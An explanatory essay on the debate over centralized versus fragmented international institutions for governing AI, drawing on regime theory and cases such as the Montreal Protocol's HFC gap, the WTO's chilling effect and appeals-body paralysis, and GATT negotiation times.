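# Centralized versus fragmented international institutions for governing AI

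## What do centralized and fragmented governance mean, and where did the debate begin?

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) covers the rules, standards and organizations through which countries jointly influence how people build and use AI. Countries can give this work to one central body, spread it over many bodies with overlapping tasks, or choose something in between. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) trace the demand for international rules to the cross-border effects of AI systems and the cross-border operations of the companies that develop them. They also warn that a country with light regulation might gain an edge in fields such as autonomous weapons, which gives every country a reason to want the others bound by rules too.

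Scholars of international relations had argued for decades about how to organize cooperation on trade or the environment before anyone asked the same question about AI. The AI debate took shape in three texts from 2019 and 2020 by researchers linked to the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. The best known, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), uses the history of other international institutions to address the question. Countries have still not created a central body for AI. An October 2026 review essay, *Architecture Without an Architect?*, describes international responses to AI as fragmented, unevenly representative and mostly non-binding.

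### Regimes and regime complexes

The oldest term in the debate is "regime". Cihon, Maas and Kemp take their definition from the political scientist Stephen Krasner, whose *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982) defined a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which the expectations of states and other actors converge in one area of international relations. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. In trade, one principle is that open markets make countries richer. Norms are general rights and obligations, such as the duty to treat all trading partners equally. Rules are specific instructions to do or not do something, such as a ceiling on the tariff for steel. Decision-making procedures are the usual ways of reaching and carrying out a collective choice, such as a negotiating round.

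A regime in this sense is different from an organization; the protection of diplomats, for example, is a regime with no headquarters. Krasner reserves the word for arrangements that outlast shifts in power and short-term interest, which excludes single bargains. He also distinguishes changes within a regime, where states alter its rules or procedures, from a change of regime, where they alter its underlying principles and norms. Spies who bug an embassy weaken the regime that protects diplomats, but they don't challenge its norms because they act in secret. Krasner argues that the Iranian government challenged the regime itself when it backed the seizure of American diplomats.

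One subject can fall under several regimes at once. Raustiala and Victor, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, published in 2004, gave this situation its name after studying who owns the genetic material in seeds and plants. They found five sets of international arrangements on the question:

- a 1961 convention on the rights of plant breeders
- agreements negotiated at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization
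- a network of crop research centers with large gene banks
- the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property
- the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity

Different groups of countries and agencies shaped these arrangements on different timetables, and there was no agreed ranking to determine which prevailed when they conflicted. Raustiala and Victor called such a set of arrangements a regime complex, "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions" for one issue area. They expected that as a complex developed, old rules would constrain new ones, governments would seek out the forum that suited them best, and inconsistencies would accumulate where the regimes overlapped. Negotiators would often write broad rules and leave whoever applied them to resolve the contradictions.

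Cihon and his co-authors use a later definition, from a 2013 article by Amandine Orsini, Jean-Frédéric Morin and Oran Young. It defines a regime complex as three or more regimes on a common issue, with overlapping membership and interactions that can cause problems. As Cihon and his co-authors give it, the definition drops the 2004 requirement that hierarchy be absent. This small difference is useful to them because they ask whether someone should design a "centralised regime complex" for AI, a phrase that fits awkwardly with the 2004 definition.

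### Fragmentation and centralization

The term "fragmentation" comes from research on environmental politics. Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009), in *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, observed that a single regime seldom governs a whole field. More often, a patchwork of institutions governs it, and these differ in kind, membership, geographic reach and subject. Cihon and colleagues describe this more briefly as a patchwork of institutions that work on one issue area but differ in scope, membership and often rules.

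Biermann and colleagues insist that fragmentation is relative. Its opposite would be a field in which every relevant country accepts the same framework, takes part in the same decisions and shares a core of commitments, and they could find hardly any such field in practice. Even the convention on the rights of the child, with 193 parties when they wrote, lacked the United States and Somalia. What varies is how much fragmentation there is and how well the pieces fit together:

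- In *synergistic* fragmentation, one core institution includes almost all countries and ties the other arrangements to it. The treaties on the ozone layer work this way: countries have ratified different sets of amendments, but all the amendments hang from the same convention and protocol.
- In *cooperative* fragmentation, the links are looser and some important countries may stay outside the core, yet the parts avoid open conflict. The example in 2009 was climate policy, where the United States belonged to the UN climate convention but not to its Kyoto Protocol.
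- In *conflictive* fragmentation, barely connected institutions hold contradictory norms, and rival groups of countries stand behind them. Plant genetic resources are the example again, with the biodiversity convention affirming states' rights over their biological resources and the trade agreement strengthening private intellectual property.

Biermann and colleagues meant "fragmentation" as a neutral term that does not by itself imply failure. They avoided "decentralization" because it presupposes a center. Cihon and colleagues use both words to mean much the same thing, but concede that some readers hear "decentralization" as praise and "fragmentation" as a complaint.

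They use their own definition of centralization, which is the degree to which a single global institution houses the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues or technologies. A few paragraphs later they also define it as an arrangement in which one umbrella body has authority over an issue, which describes only one end of that scale. The first definition is more useful because it allows for degrees, and they say that some fragmentation will persist as long as the world has no global government.

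Trade governance is much more centralized than environmental governance. Most of the world's trade rules fall under the World Trade Organization (WTO), though countries also sign regional and bilateral trade deals. The environment has no equivalent organization. The UN has an environment program, but treaty bodies don't have to defer to it when their work overlaps. Biermann and colleagues put the number of multilateral environmental agreements in force at more than 700, most of which had evolved independently. Morin, who co-wrote the 2013 article and co-directs the International Environmental Agreements Database (IEADB), gives the database's size as more than 3,000 treaties. But the IEADB counts amendments as agreements, and it includes bilateral treaties as well as agreements that ended or never took effect. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to how many multilateral agreements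 a government might have to deal with at one time.

Whether governance counts as centralized or fragmented depends on where one draws the boundary of the field. Environmental policy as a whole is scattered, while ozone policy within it is tightly integrated. Some experts deny that AI is a single field and see it as a collection of different technologies whose risks vary by industry. Cihon and colleagues call this objection important but not entirely convincing, and point out that countries run ministries for energy and the environment, subjects whose boundaries are just as blurred. The comparison shows that an organization can work despite blurred boundaries, but not which AI issues belong together. Cihon and colleagues leave that open, noting that a central body could take only the most dangerous uses, such as autonomous weapons and AI-enabled cyberwarfare, or could govern an input such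 as large-scale computing power.

### The institutions of 2019 and 2020

Most of the bodies then working on AI existed for other purposes. They included the International Labour Organization, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the international organizations for shipping, civil aviation and technical standards. Diplomats had amended the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic to cover autonomous vehicles, and were negotiating over lethal autonomous weapons under a treaty on conventional arms. The World Health Organization and the ITU had set up a group on AI for health in July 2018. In May 2019 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, endorsed a set of AI principles, which Cihon (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, called the first international agreement of its kind. One new body, the Global Partnership on AI, was devoted entirely to AI. It grew out of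 a Canadian-French proposal for an expert panel and, according to *Governing Data and Artificial Intelligence for Health Care*, dates from June 2020. Cihon, Maas and Kemp doubted that the older organizations would achieve much, because many had patchy membership, had not been created with AI in mind and could not enforce their decisions. The activity grew nonetheless. Tallberg and colleagues cite a Council of Europe inventory that attributes 166 AI governance initiatives from 2015 to 2021 to international organizations and 154 to national authorities. They describe the result as a strongly decentralized regime complex.

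### The three texts

The first text in the debate, Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance*, came out in April 2019. Cihon was then a research affiliate at the Center for the Governance of AI, part of the Future of Humanity Institute, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative funded the work. Cihon (2019) argued that existing international standards bodies could do much of the coordinating that AI requires. He also thought that a specialized treaty body might suit AI research and development well, and noted that such a body could later take over standards already in use, but he left its design as a separate subject.

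Cihon wrote the second text with Matthijs Maas, who worked at the University of Copenhagen's law faculty and at the same Oxford center, and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The three contributed equally and listed their names in random order. They released the paper in January 2020, ahead of a conference on AI, ethics and society in New York that February. They were less favorable to central institutions in this paper than in 2019, when all three signed a submission to a UN panel that called for specialized, centralized agencies on AI.

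The third text, *Fragmentation and the Future* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp 2020), is the journal version, published in *Global Policy* that December. It keeps the conference paper's question, considerations and both conclusions. Its abstract specifies the history of environment, trade and security regimes, where the earlier abstract refers only to "other international regimes". It also applies all the trade-offs to one case, the possible development of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the conference paper, such machines appear only as one AI issue among many. Maas later extended the analysis in a book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), which is the subject of the 2026 review.

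### What an argument from history can show

Each argument in the conference paper starts with a claim from existing research on fragmentation and regime complexes, such as the claim that central bodies are slow to set up. The paper illustrates the claim with one or more episodes from the history of trade, climate, health or arms control, and then considers whether AI resembles those episodes in the respects that matter. It examines centralization in general rather than any particular organization.

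An argument of this kind can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. If a central institution has failed to adapt even once, then central institutions can fail to adapt, and anyone who designs a new one should plan for it. The paper gives no rule for choosing its cases, so a reader cannot tell how many counterexamples were left out. It also includes no statistical test, which would be hard to run because the world has only a handful of large issue areas and these differ in much more than their structure.

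Cause is harder to establish. Even if the WTO has been more effective than the bodies that govern the environment, the reason may be its central structure or the support of powerful states, which could have produced both the structure and the success. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that the WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had the backing of the United States and may simply have expressed state power in institutional form. Susan Strange had raised this doubt about the whole line of research in the 1982 volume that Krasner introduced. She argued that talk of regimes hides the power and interests that really drive behavior, and that such arrangements are easily upset when either one shifts. If Strange was right, the choice between one body and many matters much less than Cihon and colleagues' question implies. Krasner thought it would take some courage to say that regimes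 make no difference at all, and most contributors took the middle position that regimes can change outcomes when states acting separately would all end up worse off. AI plausibly meets that condition where countries would each prefer to be careful but fear falling behind, but not where a country simply wants to stay ahead of its rivals.

### Six considerations and two conclusions

Cihon and colleagues weigh six considerations and assign each to a side.

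| Consideration | What it concerns | Side it favors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political power | How much influence an institution has over states and over other institutions | Centralization |
| Efficiency and participation | What it costs to run the system and to take part in it | Centralization |
| Slowness and brittleness | How long a body takes to set up, and whether it can then adapt and resist capture by an interest | Fragmentation |
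| Breadth versus depth | Whether an agreement can have both many members and strict rules | Fragmentation |
| Forum shopping | What happens when states and companies can choose, leave or create institutions to get the result they prefer | Depends on design |
| Policy coordination | Whether rules on related issues fit together | Depends on design |

Two considerations favor each side and two are undecided, but they are unweighted, so the count doesn't show which side is stronger. A government that expects AI to change quickly may care most about brittleness, while a small country that cannot send delegates to a dozen meetings may care most about cost.

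They first conclude that the outcome depends on the exact design of the central body. An adaptable and powerful institution that covered a coherent set of issues could improve on fragmentation, but a badly designed one could be worse than none, because international institutions are hard to reform and a weak one can hinder better attempts.

The paper's second conclusion was that fragmentation would probably last for some time and should be monitored systematically in the meantime, perhaps by the OECD or the board that coordinates the UN's agencies. The monitor would check whether the separate bodies contradict one another, take steps to work together, and act to fill gaps in existing rules. The findings would inform a decision on whether to centralize further. The paper sets no threshold for that decision, so two governments could read the same findings and disagree about whether to do so.

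## What could one central body do that many separate ones cannot?

Cihon and colleagues count two considerations in favor of centralization, political power and efficiency, but the history they draw on only partly supports each.

### Political power

The argument from power has four steps:

1. International institutions hold some authority over rules, norms and knowledge that no single government controls.
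2. When one institution governs a subject, it holds most of this authority. When many do, each holds a little.
3. An institution with concentrated authority has more influence over its member states and over other organizations whose work touches its own.
4. It can therefore settle conflicts between rules, which separate institutions of equal rank cannot do.

The internet is one of their examples of the fourth step. Separate bodies deal with its technical standards, cybercrime, human rights and warfare. The UN's Internet Governance Forum discusses subjects that cut across these areas, but it has no mandate to negotiate agreements or even consolidate principles.

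Cihon and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how AI will develop, and that a central body could employ forecasters and act on their findings across the whole field. They cite research that associates uncertainty about technology with somewhat more centralized regimes. That research concerns what governments tend to choose when they are unsure, not whether the choice works.

### Hydrofluorocarbons

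One of their most notable examples of the problems that arise without a central authority is hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans. Manufacturers replaced many of these with HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. Over a century, a ton of the most common one, HFC-134a, warms the climate about 1,300 times as much as a ton of carbon dioxide.

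Cihon and colleagues write that the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of HFCs. The treaty itself was neutral on them, but its fund for developing countries paid firms to convert to them. According to Climate Action Network Europe's *Ozone and climate at the crossroads* (2002), the fund did not consider global warming when it approved projects, even though hydrocarbons or ammonia could have been used instead for many of the same purposes. The switch still helped the climate somewhat, because the CFC that HFC-134a typically replaced is nearly eight times as strong a greenhouse gas (Andersen, Brack and Depledge, *A Global Response to HFCs*, 2014).

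The Montreal Protocol did not control HFCs, so they fell under the 1992 climate convention, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol listed them by name. But Kyoto gave each rich country a single target for a basket of gases, so a government could meet its target without cutting HFCs. Developing countries, where use was growing, had no targets. Andersen and colleagues concluded in 2014 that neither the Montreal Protocol nor the climate treaties were dealing with HFCs effectively. They cited projections that continued growth would add up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

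In one case the two regimes worked against each other. A scheme under the Kyoto Protocol paid factories in developing countries to destroy HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Some companies made more HCFC-22 just to earn money from destroying the by-product. But HCFC-22 damages the ozone layer, and the members of the Montreal Protocol were trying to phase it out.

Governments finally closed the gap by amending the Montreal Protocol in Kigali, Rwanda. Cihon and colleagues date the amendment to 2015, but the UK government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) says it was agreed on 15 October 2016 and took effect on 1 January 2019. According to the research institute IISD (2016), developed countries agreed to start cutting HFCs by 2019, most developing countries agreed to freeze their use in 2024, and a group that includes India and the Gulf states agreed to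 freeze theirs in 2028. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat urged all 198 parties to the protocol to ratify the amendment by October 2026. Madagascar became the 174th country to do so in August 2026, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026).

Nineteen years passed between Kyoto and Kigali, and the split between the treaties explains only some of the delay. Donor governments were reluctant to let the ozone fund weigh a problem outside the ozone treaty's scope, and some opponents of an amendment argued that HFCs already belonged to the climate regime. A single body for the atmosphere would have removed both excuses. But groups of countries proposed an amendment every year from 2009, and for years other governments blocked even negotiations on it. Large emerging economies were especially wary, and the objections included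 what substitutes would cost, whether they would work and who would help pay. In 2013 the European Union asked the annual climate conference merely to urge action under the Montreal Protocol, and could not get consensus for that either. Nearly every government belonged to both treaties, so a merged body would have needed the consent of the same governments.

The ozone treaty was also better suited to regulating HFCs. Its members already controlled the production and consumption of industrial chemicals, its staff knew the refrigeration industry, and its fund had a predictable income. Climate negotiators had to deal with emissions from the whole economy, of which HFCs were a small part. If governments had merged the two regimes in 1992, HFCs might have ended up in the slower climate process. For AI, this case supports giving someone the authority to make a specialized body consider harms outside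 its mandate, but it is much weaker evidence for merging such bodies.

### The chilling effect of trade rules

Cihon and colleagues give the WTO as an example of a central body with real power. Its members must treat each other's goods equally, and countries that break the rules can face trade retaliation through its dispute procedure, although the appeals stage has since stopped working. Cihon and colleagues say the WTO became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties censored themselves by leaving out trade measures. They take this "chilling" effect from the political scientist Robyn Eckersley's article *The Big Chill* (2004).

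*The WTO and Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Eckersley, 2003) makes an earlier version of the argument and explains that trade measures matter so much because they make it costly to stay outside a treaty. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that have not joined, and by May 2003 only 11 countries had failed to ratify the ozone treaties. But a WTO member that loses sales because of such a restriction can challenge it. The country that imposed the restriction must then show that it is necessary and that no milder measure would work. Trade negotiators have no equivalent obligation to show that their agreements are compatible with environmental treaties.

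Eckersley's best evidence is the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, which governs the movement of living genetically modified organisms across borders. Negotiations collapsed in February 1999 over how the protocol would relate to WTO rules, and Eckersley concludes that its trade restrictions would have gone further if those rules had not existed. This is hard to verify because the countries that resisted tight restrictions, including the United States, Canada and Argentina, were major exporters of agricultural and biotechnology products and had commercial reasons to resist anyway. They may have used WTO rules to justify a position they already held.

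The wider evidence is mixed. By 2003 no country had brought a formal WTO case against an environmental treaty, perhaps because the fear was exaggerated, or perhaps because negotiators had already removed whatever a rival might challenge. Brack and Gray (2003), in *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the WTO*, found trade measures in almost 30 environmental treaties and reported that they were becoming more common, so fear of a challenge had not stopped negotiators from using them altogether. But their count cannot show how many measures negotiators left out or weakened. WTO judges also became more accommodating. They first ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries whose fleets did not protect sea turtles, because the United States had given Asian countries less time to comply than Caribbean ones. In 2001, after the United States had changed how it applied the law, they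 accepted the ban. The uncertainty has lasted, though, and Das, van Asselt and colleagues (2019) still saw a risk that national climate measures would conflict with trade rules.

Whether the chill is good or bad depends on what one wants from the stronger institution. Cihon and colleagues count it as a sign of useful power, and it is useful for trade because it keeps trade rules consistent. Environmentalists object that a trade body is limiting what treaties can do about environmental harm. The Wilson Center's *The WTO and MEAs* reports their complaint alongside one from many in business, who believe that environmental negotiators pay too little attention to trade rules.

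A central AI body would pose the same problem. If governments told it to prevent dangerous uses of AI, trade negotiators might hesitate to accept clauses that stop countries from inspecting AI systems. If they told it mainly to spread the technology, it could discourage other institutions from writing safety rules. The body's potential power is therefore a reason to centralize only if its mandate is likely to be good. Countries put up with WTO rules because membership opens foreign markets and breaking the rules can bring sanctions. A central AI body with nothing comparable to offer or withhold would probably have less influence.

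### Efficiency and participation

The second argument is about efficiency. Every international institution needs a secretariat, subject experts, regular meetings and reports from its members. Institutions with overlapping work each pay for these separately, and governments also pay to keep up with all of them. One body could share its staff across subjects, hold its meetings in one place and ask for one report. This should save money and also widen participation, because governments with few officials would miss fewer meetings.

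Countries can join so many related and overlapping agreements that they struggle to take part in them and carry them out. Environmental lawyers call this "treaty congestion". Delegates travel from forum to forum, officials write a separate report for each body, and secretariats repeat each other's work. For example, Andersen and colleagues suggested that countries report HFC production and consumption to the ozone regime and HFC emissions to the climate regime. There were good technical reasons for this, but many developing countries did not yet have a clear picture of their own HFC use.

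Cihon and colleagues say that AI governance already has the same difficulty. Meetings happen at the same time in different parts of the world, which burdens civil society groups, and each institution has to hire its own machine learning experts, who are in high demand. They don't quantify either problem. Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) analyzed 1,041 policy documents from nine major international bodies, covering a decade of AI governance. That is about a hundred a year, which gives a rough idea of the reading involved, although some of the bodies are regional and few governments would need to follow all nine. The World Economic Forum's *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus* describes civil society organizations that struggle to find technical help while governments pursue parallel strategies. None of this evidence shows how much a merger would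 save.

A single body may save countries less than the number of separate institutions suggests. Even inside the WTO, one committee handles environmental labels, another handles fishing subsidies, and a third negotiates over environmental treaties, so a small delegation still has to choose which to attend. Smaller steps than a merger can also help. The Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions on chemicals and waste share a secretariat but remain separate treaties. The Montreal Protocol's fund pays for ozone offices in developing countries, and UNEP, the UN's environment program, helped some of them include environmental negotiators in their trade delegations.

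Civil society groups benefit from a central forum only if they can take part in it. In 1996, the WTO's General Council noted a broadly held view that nongovernmental organizations could not take part directly in its work or meetings. A group with little money might prefer several open forums to a single closed one, even if it could attend them only occasionally.

### Is structure the wrong problem?

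Both arguments assume that an institution's structure affects what governments do. Cihon and colleagues raise the possibility that it doesn't, and that the obstacle to governing AI is geopolitical. If American backing made the WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) strong, copying their structure without a comparable sponsor would produce a weak institution. Greenspon (2020) recounts in *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems* that Henry Morgenthau, the US treasury secretary, called cooperation "the wisest and most effective way to protect our national interests" at the close of the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, which led to the World Bank and the IMF.

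A new central body would not remove the rivalries between states, and the countries that lead in AI have shown little interest in sponsoring strict rules. Cihon and colleagues noted in 2020 that states with a technological advantage had broadly opposed a ban on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) describes the United States and China as competing for technological supremacy, and finds that most AI governance goes no further than transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint. Chatham House adds that middle powers have become somewhat less willing to support strict rules because they fear losing access to the most advanced systems. *Digital Disintegration*, an essay on state control of AI supply chains, describes governments forming "techno-blocs" outside multilateral institutions and using tools such as export controls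 on advanced chips.

It could even make matters worse by using up scarce political attention and taking discussions away from bodies with experience. Cihon and colleagues draw this point from Calestous Juma, a scholar of science and development policy who opposed a world environment organization. In July 2000, after the French prime minister had called for one, Juma, in *Stunting Green Progress*, answered its advocates point by point:

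- They said that too many uncoordinated agencies were doing the work. Juma replied that environmental problems need specialized institutions, since the methods for slowing global warming do little for endangered species, and that one agency for all of them would have to cover every human activity.
- They wanted stronger enforcement. Juma replied that treaties lacked it because governments could not agree on how it should work, and that many developing countries feared another source of conditions and sanctions like the World Bank and the IMF.
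- They hoped that an agency would bring money and technology to poorer countries. Juma saw no reason to expect rich governments to keep promises to a new agency that they had not kept under existing treaties.
- They wanted a counterweight to the WTO. Juma thought it better to build environmental concerns into trade policy itself.

*The Perils of Centralizing Global Environmental Governance* (Juma, 2000) also argued that a new organization would add a layer of bureaucracy above the existing ones instead of replacing them. The point about enforcement applies best to AI, because a new organization would not resolve a disagreement over who may inspect or punish whom. The advice on trade looks weaker in hindsight, since Eckersley found the WTO's committee on trade and the environment in stalemate by 2003, after years of attempting roughly what Juma recommended. But she was no more hopeful about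 a counterweight to the WTO, because governments that would not change the trade rules from within were unlikely to create a rival organization to force the change.

The United States was the WTO's most important backer, yet it lost the shrimp case and changed its practice. This is some evidence that central bodies do more than express the power of their sponsors. But the stakes were modest, and the case gives no reason to think a government would accept a similar ruling on technology it considered vital to its security.

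Cihon and colleagues do not answer Juma directly, but they say that the structure of cooperation can be critical to its success and that early choices tend to last. For instance, the Kyoto negotiators took their system of targets and timetables largely from the Montreal Protocol, whose negotiators had drawn on an earlier air pollution treaty. Most countries still frame their climate pledges this way. The Montreal Protocol also supports a stronger reply to Juma, because its design changed governments' interests. Its restrictions on trade with non-members and its fund for developing countries gave governments new reasons to join. But it was a specialized treaty with no world environment organization above it, so it is a better argument for well-chosen incentives than for centralization.

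## Would a central body be too slow to build and too rigid to change?

Slowness and brittleness are separate claims, although Cihon and colleagues treat them as one consideration. Countries might spend a decade agreeing on an institution that then adapts well, or quickly set up one that can never change its own rules. The evidence for slowness comes from treaty negotiations, while the evidence for brittleness comes from what happened to institutions many years after governments founded them.

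### How long negotiations take

Cihon and colleagues draw their evidence mainly from trade. Before the WTO existed, countries negotiated tariff cuts in rounds under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% cut. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Each percentage point therefore took about 0.3 months in 1947 and 2.4 months in the Uruguay Round, nearly eight times as long.

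The number of parties is the obvious explanation, though countries can't have been bargaining pair by pair. Since *n* countries form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, going from 19 countries to 125 raised the number of pairs 45-fold, from 171 to 7,750, while the time per point rose only eightfold. VoxEU's *Reviving WTO* notes that until 2003 the United States, the main European countries and a few other rich ones always led the talks. For decades the other members did not expect small developing countries to cut their own tariffs.

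The two rounds also differed in content. The WTO lists tariffs as the only subject in 1947, whereas the Uruguay Round also covered services and intellectual property and created the WTO itself. Even the tariff figures don't match, because the 26% is an average for the United States alone and the 38% is an average for industrial countries. The economics site VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long?* gives the figures for all eight completed rounds, from which one can work out the months per point:

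| Round | Start | Members | Months | Average tariff cut | Months per point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geneva I | 1947 | 19 | 8 | 26% | 0.3 |
| Annecy | 1949 | 20 | 8 | 3% | 2.7 |
| Torquay | 1950 | 33 | 8 | 4% | 2.0 |
| Geneva II | 1955 | 35 | 16 | 3% | 5.3 |
| Dillon | 1960 | 40 | 10 | 4% | 2.5 |
| Kennedy | 1963 | 74 | 42 | 37% | 1.1 |
| Tokyo | 1974 | 84 | 74 | 33% | 2.2 |
| Uruguay | 1986 | 125 | 91 | 38% | 2.4 |

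Later rounds took longer, but not consistently longer per point. Geneva II, with 35 members, took more than twice as long per point as the Uruguay Round, and the Kennedy Round, with 74, was faster than any except the first, in 1947. That first round is the outlier, perhaps because the easy cuts were still available. Cihon and colleagues compare only 1947 with 1986, which makes the trend look much neater than it was.

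Smaller deals provide better evidence that the number of partners affects how long talks take. Moser and Rose, in their 2012 discussion paper *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, which took 28 months on average. They estimated that doubling the number of partners lowers the rate at which ongoing talks end in a deal by about 36%, and that including countries from different regions roughly halves it. Whether a deal covered services as well as goods made no significant difference. But *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*, which counts individual provisions instead, finds that deeper agreements take longer to negotiate and ratify.

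Smaller deals are quicker, but each binds only the few countries that sign it, while the Uruguay Round settled terms for 125 parties at once. According to the WTO's *Uruguay Round*, the talks took four years of preparation to launch and ran past their planned 1990 finish, but the extra years allowed more progress on services and intellectual property, as well as the creation of the WTO.

Cihon and colleagues' other example is the Kyoto Protocol, which took three years to negotiate and a little over seven more to enter into force, from December 1997 to February 2005 (they count eight). Much of the wait came from a rule that the treaty needed ratification by industrial countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States pulled out in 2001, entry into force depended on Russia, which ratified in late 2004. But Kyoto comes from environmental governance, which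 is Cihon and colleagues' main example of a fragmented field. It is evidence that ambitious treaties with many members are slow, and a fragmented system that relied on such treaties would have to repeat the process for each one.

### Have informal groups moved faster on AI?

The Uruguay Round took 91 months. If treaty talks of that length had begun in May 2019, when the OECD's members endorsed their AI principles, they would have started before ChatGPT existed and would be finishing about now, in December 2026. Cihon and colleagues worry that during a delay like this, whoever moves first sets the rules in practice. They also give two reasons to expect slow talks on AI: a few states have much more at stake than the rest, and governments know much less about the technology than the companies do. Both problems would slow down separate treaties as well as a single one.

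One alternative to a central body is informal cooperation among a few like-minded countries, which has sometimes worked quickly. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, launched its Hiroshima process on AI in May 2023 and published a code of conduct for developers that October. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries, took about two years to negotiate a binding AI treaty, finishing in May 2024. But the G7 code is voluntary, and governments can agree quickly on rules that don't bind them.

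Small groups have also been slow. Canada and France proposed their international panel on AI in 2018, the United States vetoed it in the G7 in 2019, and its successor, the Global Partnership on AI, started only in June 2020. The UN, with 193 members, took about as long to produce something similar. Its members committed to a scientific panel on AI in September 2024 and set it up in August 2025, and the panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules*. The World AI Cooperation Organization was also founded quickly, which suggests that a formal body need not take years to create. Expert committees on AI standards have run late even though they need no treaty.

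Even two countries can take a long time to agree when they are rivals. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and, according to *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026), resumed talks in May 2026. The paper still describes them as two AI superpowers with shared risks and no shared rules. How much a government gives up by agreeing seems to be the best predictor of speed in these cases, followed by the number of governments.

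Faster institutions would not solve everything. The UN panel argues that the basic research policymakers would need to write good rules is also behind. A body that wrote binding rules in five months might therefore write bad ones.

### Capture

An institution suffers regulatory capture when it comes to serve the interests it is supposed to regulate. Cihon and colleagues argue that centralization may make this easier, because a company has to lobby only one organization. They cite "undue corporate influence" in the World Health Organization during the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic.

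The case is weaker than this wording implies, and the same paper's summary table says only that critics accused the WHO of it. The WHO declared a pandemic in June 2009, governments bought large amounts of vaccine, and the virus turned out to be milder than many had feared. Critics then pointed out that some of the WHO's advisers had financial ties to drug companies. An independent review in 2011 criticized how the WHO handled conflicts of interest but found no evidence of wrongdoing. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which belongs to a different international organization, also investigated the WHO in 2010 and published its criticisms. Merging institutions removes this kind of outside check.

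Cihon and colleagues also give the counterargument that when there are many small bodies, powerful actors can afford to send people to all of them and weaker ones can't. A single forum makes lobbying cheaper for everyone, and the saving matters most to a group that could otherwise afford to attend only one or two meetings. A large AI company could probably cover a dozen forums easily. Centralization therefore makes both capture and opposition to it cheaper, and which effect is larger depends on whether the central body lets outside groups in.

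### Path dependence and the WTO's appeals body

An institution's early choices constrain later ones, because the people who benefit from its rules usually have a say in changing them. Cihon and colleagues cite the International Labour Organization (ILO), which had great difficulty in the 1990s reforming who takes part and how it makes rules. Since 1919 the ILO has divided its seats among governments, employers and trade unions. Opening it to other groups means asking those who hold seats to share their influence.

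The WTO has since provided a much more dramatic example. Its Appellate Body normally has seven members and needs three to hear each appeal. The United States refused to approve new appointments, and when two terms expired on 10 December 2019, only one member remained (*U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear*, 2020). A country that loses a case can now keep the ruling from taking legal force by appealing to a body that cannot hear the appeal. By early 2022, this had happened in 21 disputes.

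Governments have not managed to repair the WTO's dispute system. In June 2022 they set a deadline of 2024 to restore it and missed it, and a day of talks on wider reform at a ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 had no meaningful outcome, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). On 24 November 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). That autumn, Norway's ambassador, Petter Ølberg, said of WTO negotiations, "Are we optimistic? If I'm honest, not really" (Trade β Blog, *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus*, 2026).

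This is close to what Cihon and colleagues mean when they warn that a regime "might break before it bends". The United States complains that the appeals body's judges created obligations that members had never accepted, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Because the body's rulings carried weight, the United States had a reason to disable it, and the WTO's practice of deciding by consensus made that possible.

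But the failure is only partial. Panels still hear cases at the first stage, and some members have agreed to use arbitration among themselves instead of appeals. A different appointment rule, such as one that let judges stay until members had chosen their successors, might have prevented the problem. The consensus rule is a more direct cause than centralization, and many small institutions have the same rule.

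### One large failure or several small ones

If a central body fails, it fails at everything it does. Cihon and colleagues add that a decentralized system would fail in the same way only if all of its institutions broke at once. Suppose each of five bodies has a 20% chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, compared with 1 in 5 for a single body.

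This is reassuring only if the five institutions do the same job. If each covers a different area, such as biological weapons or military AI, any single failure leaves a gap, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. So fragmentation protects against failure to the extent that institutions duplicate each other's work, which counts as waste in the efficiency argument. It is also doubtful that the institutions would fail independently, since a powerful country that turns against international cooperation can abandon several at once.

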